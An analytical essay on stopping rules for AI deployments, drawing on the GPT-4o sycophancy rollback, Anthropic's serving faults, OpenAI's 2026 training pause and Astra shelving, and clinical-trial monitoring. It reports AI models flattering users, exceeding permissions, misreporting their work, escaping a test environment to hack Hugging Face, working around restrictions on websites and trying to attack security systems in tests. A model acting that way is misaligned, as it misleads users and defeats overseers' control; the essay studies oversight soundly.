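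OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

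Most measurements had looked good before the release. OpenAI's standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior discouraged it.

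The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had also used as a new reward. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. If users prefer an agreeable model, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the test then records an improvement, however many users it includes.

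The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

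In hindsight, the right measure was the share of replies that endorse a user's bad plan or false belief. If the old version did this on 10% of 400 independent probes, testing the new version on 400 as well would give 80% power to detect a rise to about 17%. OpenAI has not published how much sycophancy rose, so outsiders can't tell whether such a test would have detected the increase.

Delaying every release until someone had resolved the testers' objections would probably have caught the problem too, but might also have delayed harmless updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not report how often testers were uneasy about the others.

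### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for longer contexts, the second corrupted the output, and the third was a compiler error that affected how the servers chose the next token. The fix dates in the table come from FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

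| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Start of the routing fault, at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| August 25 and 26 | Start of the other two faults |
| August 31 | Peak of the routing fault, at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| September 2 | Rollback of the change that corrupted output |
| September 4 | First routing fix, and rollback of the compiler error for Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Rollback of the compiler error for Opus 3 |
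| September 16 and 18 | Completion of the routing fix on Google's and Amazon's cloud services |

The routing fault reached about 30% of Claude Code users at least once. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. One easily recognized symptom was Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers (McAllister, 2025, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*). Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

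A rough calculation shows how many test questions it takes to detect a routing fault from the average score over all requests. Anthropic did not publish how much the fault reduced accuracy, so suppose normal servers answer 80% of the questions correctly and the wrong servers answer 70%.

| Comparison | Expected difference | Independent questions needed on each side for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| All requests before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 0.08 points | about 3.9 million |
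| All requests before and after, 16% misrouted | 1.6 points | about 10,000 |
| Normal servers and wrong servers | 10 points | about 290 |

In hindsight, running the same battery on every type of server and raising an alarm at a 7-point gap would have been far more sensitive than watching the average. Detecting the corrupted output required a different measure, such as the share of English answers that contain another script, though this is easier to think of after Thai characters have appeared. If another script normally appears in one answer per 100,000 and a fault raises the rate to one per 1,000, an alarm at three cases in 10,000 answers would catch the fault more than 99% of the time and give a false alarm about once in 6,500 checks.

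Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Even so, its evaluations did not at first reproduce the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. One of those problems came from lowering the default reasoning effort. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results before the change, and it accepted them in return for faster answers. Users disagreed about how much loss in quality was acceptable, and more precise tests could not have settled that.

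For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic has since added waiting periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers get.

### Decisions in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 came after agents it had created broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for the latest models the company intended to deploy.

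OpenAI had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule this level out. A rule that tightens controls when danger can't be ruled out has an advantage over one that requires proof of danger, because a weak or noisy test leads to more caution instead of less.

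When OpenAI's new internal monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to a complete tripwire because it specifies an action, a time limit and the people responsible, but OpenAI has not published how strong the evidence must be before the monitor raises this alert.

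In November, OpenAI described a further safeguard for research systems, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026).

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model had also become more persistent, a benefit OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no number for the bar in the published statements.

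OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the original Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. The post does not give a passing score or the number of attack tests. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

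Anthropic's clearest halt of 2026 followed confirmed incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

| Decision | What prompted it | Numerical level published in advance |
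|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | User feedback and internal signals | None |
| Fixes to Anthropic's servers, September 2025 | More frequent and persistent complaints | None |
| Removal of Anthropic's line about wordiness, April 2026 | A 3% drop on one evaluation | None |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results | None; "Critical" is defined in words |
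| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception and unauthorized action than its predecessor | None |
| Suspension of internet access at Anthropic, October 2026 | Confirmed actions on real websites | None |

The companies may have used unpublished internal thresholds, but outsiders can't tell whether a company applied its threshold or adjusted it after seeing the results.

### What safety frameworks promise

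Many developers publish frameworks that state when they will strengthen safeguards or hold back a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that nine of these frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The nine include those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the frameworks put little emphasis on numerical benchmarks, though xAI's and Magic's are exceptions.

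Capability thresholds are poorly suited to detecting behavioral drift because a model can become more deceptive or sycophantic without gaining any new ability. The GPT-4o update, for example, would probably not have crossed a capability threshold.

Some commitments continue after release. OpenAI promises to reassess its safeguards if new evidence emerges, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment and monitoring of released models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. To derive a halt threshold from these harm figures, OpenAI would also need to know how much a given rise in a behavior such as deception increases the chance of such an event.

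The decision makers are all company employees or board members. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also left these decisions to people inside the company.

Companies can reach different conclusions about when to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Without a common measure, outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies faced different risks or tolerated different amounts of risk. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI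 later proposed shared thresholds for the industry but left the exact level open.

Current methods may also fail to detect a higher risk. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk. If they would not, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that risk is low, and the case for low risk will weaken as capabilities grow.

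### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers also have to decide whether to stop a trial while evidence is still coming in, and many fix their stopping rules before the first patient enrolls. *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (O'Brien and Fleming, 1979) proposed boundaries that are very strict at first and loosen as data accumulate. With five equally spaced analyses and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the trial stops if the difference between treatments exceeds 4.56 standard errors at the first analysis, or 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 at the next four. Using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 at every analysis would raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%.

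Suppose an operator applies these boundaries to an update, with 1,000 new harmful requests a day for five days and a normal harmful-answer rate of 2%. The standard error of the total count grows with the square root of the number of days, while the boundary in standard errors shrinks at the same rate. The permitted excess is therefore the same every day:

excess = 2.04 × √(5 × 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 20 harmful answers

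The operator expects 20 harmful answers a day, so the system halts if the running total reaches 41 after one day, 61 after two, 81 after three, 101 after four or 121 after five. Because only a rise counts, an unchanged system would reach one of these levels about 2.5% of the time. A system whose answers are harmful 3% of the time would usually halt on the second or third day.

Many clinical trials have an independent data monitoring board that sees the results while the trial is running and recommends whether to continue. The researchers and the sponsor usually do not see these interim results. A similar board for an AI developer could receive the raw results and the threshold before a release, so that the product team could not move the threshold afterward.

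O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries transfer less well. They make early stopping difficult so that a lucky start does not make a treatment look effective, but that caution can be misplaced when monitoring for harm. In the example, 40 harmful answers on the first day would not cause a halt, although an unchanged system would produce that many less than once in 10,000 days. Many trials use a less demanding boundary for harm than for benefit, and an operator should do the same.

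A clinical trial has a planned end and usually a control group, whereas a provider keeps a service running indefinitely and often replaces the old version for everyone. Anytime-valid tests work without a planned end date. Keeping a small, random group of users on the old version would provide a control group, but would require some extra servers.

The difference in outcomes is the hardest to remove. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but counting harmful replies depends on a judge whose errors can change with an update.

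### Graded responses

A full halt is seldom the only option. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a proposed incident-response framework for advanced models, sets out a range of measures, starting with restrictions on particular users. The table groups the main options into four levels.

| Response | When it fits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The reading is unusual, but its cause or harm is unclear | Anthropic's inquiry of August 2025 | Users remain exposed |
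| Restrict | The harm is limited to one feature, group or kind of request | Anthropic's suspension of internet access | Harm may continue elsewhere |
| Roll back | An earlier version is available and known to be safer | OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o | It does not remove a fault in memory or in servers that both versions use |
| Halt | The possible harm is severe and no safer version is available | OpenAI's training pause | People lose the whole service or project |

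An operator can combine these measures. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within hours, while the full rollback took about a day. A quick change like this reduces harm in the meantime, but it also needs testing, as Anthropic's line about wordiness showed.

### Conditions for restarting

Halting a model requires enough evidence that something is wrong, but restarting it requires evidence that the problem is gone. After a fix, the alarm may stop by chance or because too few probes were run.

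Suppose the operator in the example halts the system and will restart it only if the upper 95% confidence limit for the harmful-answer rate is below 2.5%. If the repair has brought the rate back to 2%, testing the system on about 5,600 new harmful requests gives it an 80% chance of passing. The operator should not reuse the requests that engineers used during the repair, because the repair may work only on those.

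After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restarted its work in stages. It examined each type of research task separately and let some resume under stricter controls while others waited for further changes. Its large reinforcement-learning run restarted on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind.

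For a deployed model, a staged restart could begin with a small share of users and expand only if the original probes, new probes for the fault and live complaints all stay within their limits. The operator should set these limits before the repair is finished, because the pressure to restart grows each day the service is down.

### Whether people may override a tripwire

Allowing an override makes sense because a threshold rests on guesses about costs and prior probabilities, and the person on duty may know that an alarm has a harmless cause, such as a hardware change. Halting can also hurt people who depend on the service. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

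The argument against letting managers dismiss an alarm is that alarms often come when a company least wants to stop, for example just before a release. Managers can always find a reason to dismiss an alarm at that moment, and a preset threshold exists largely to prevent this.

A strict rule binding OpenAI to its metrics would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the metrics were favorable and the doubts came from people. The case supports letting people stop a system when every measurement looks normal, but it does not support letting them keep it running after a measurement has crossed its threshold.

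An override rule can make it easier to halt a system than to keep it running. Any of several people could halt the system on their own judgment, but continuing after an alarm would require a written reason from someone who is not responsible for the product's deadline. The permission would expire after a set time, such as 24 hours, unless that person renewed it. The operator should keep a record of how overrides turned out. If nearly all the dismissed alarms were false, the threshold is probably too low, and the operator can raise it for later alarms after checking how many real failures the new level would miss.

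If the monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops. Users often know best whether they authorized an action, but they also want the task finished. Relying on their approval is reasonable when the risk is to their own files, but much less so when the agent is about to enter someone else's system.
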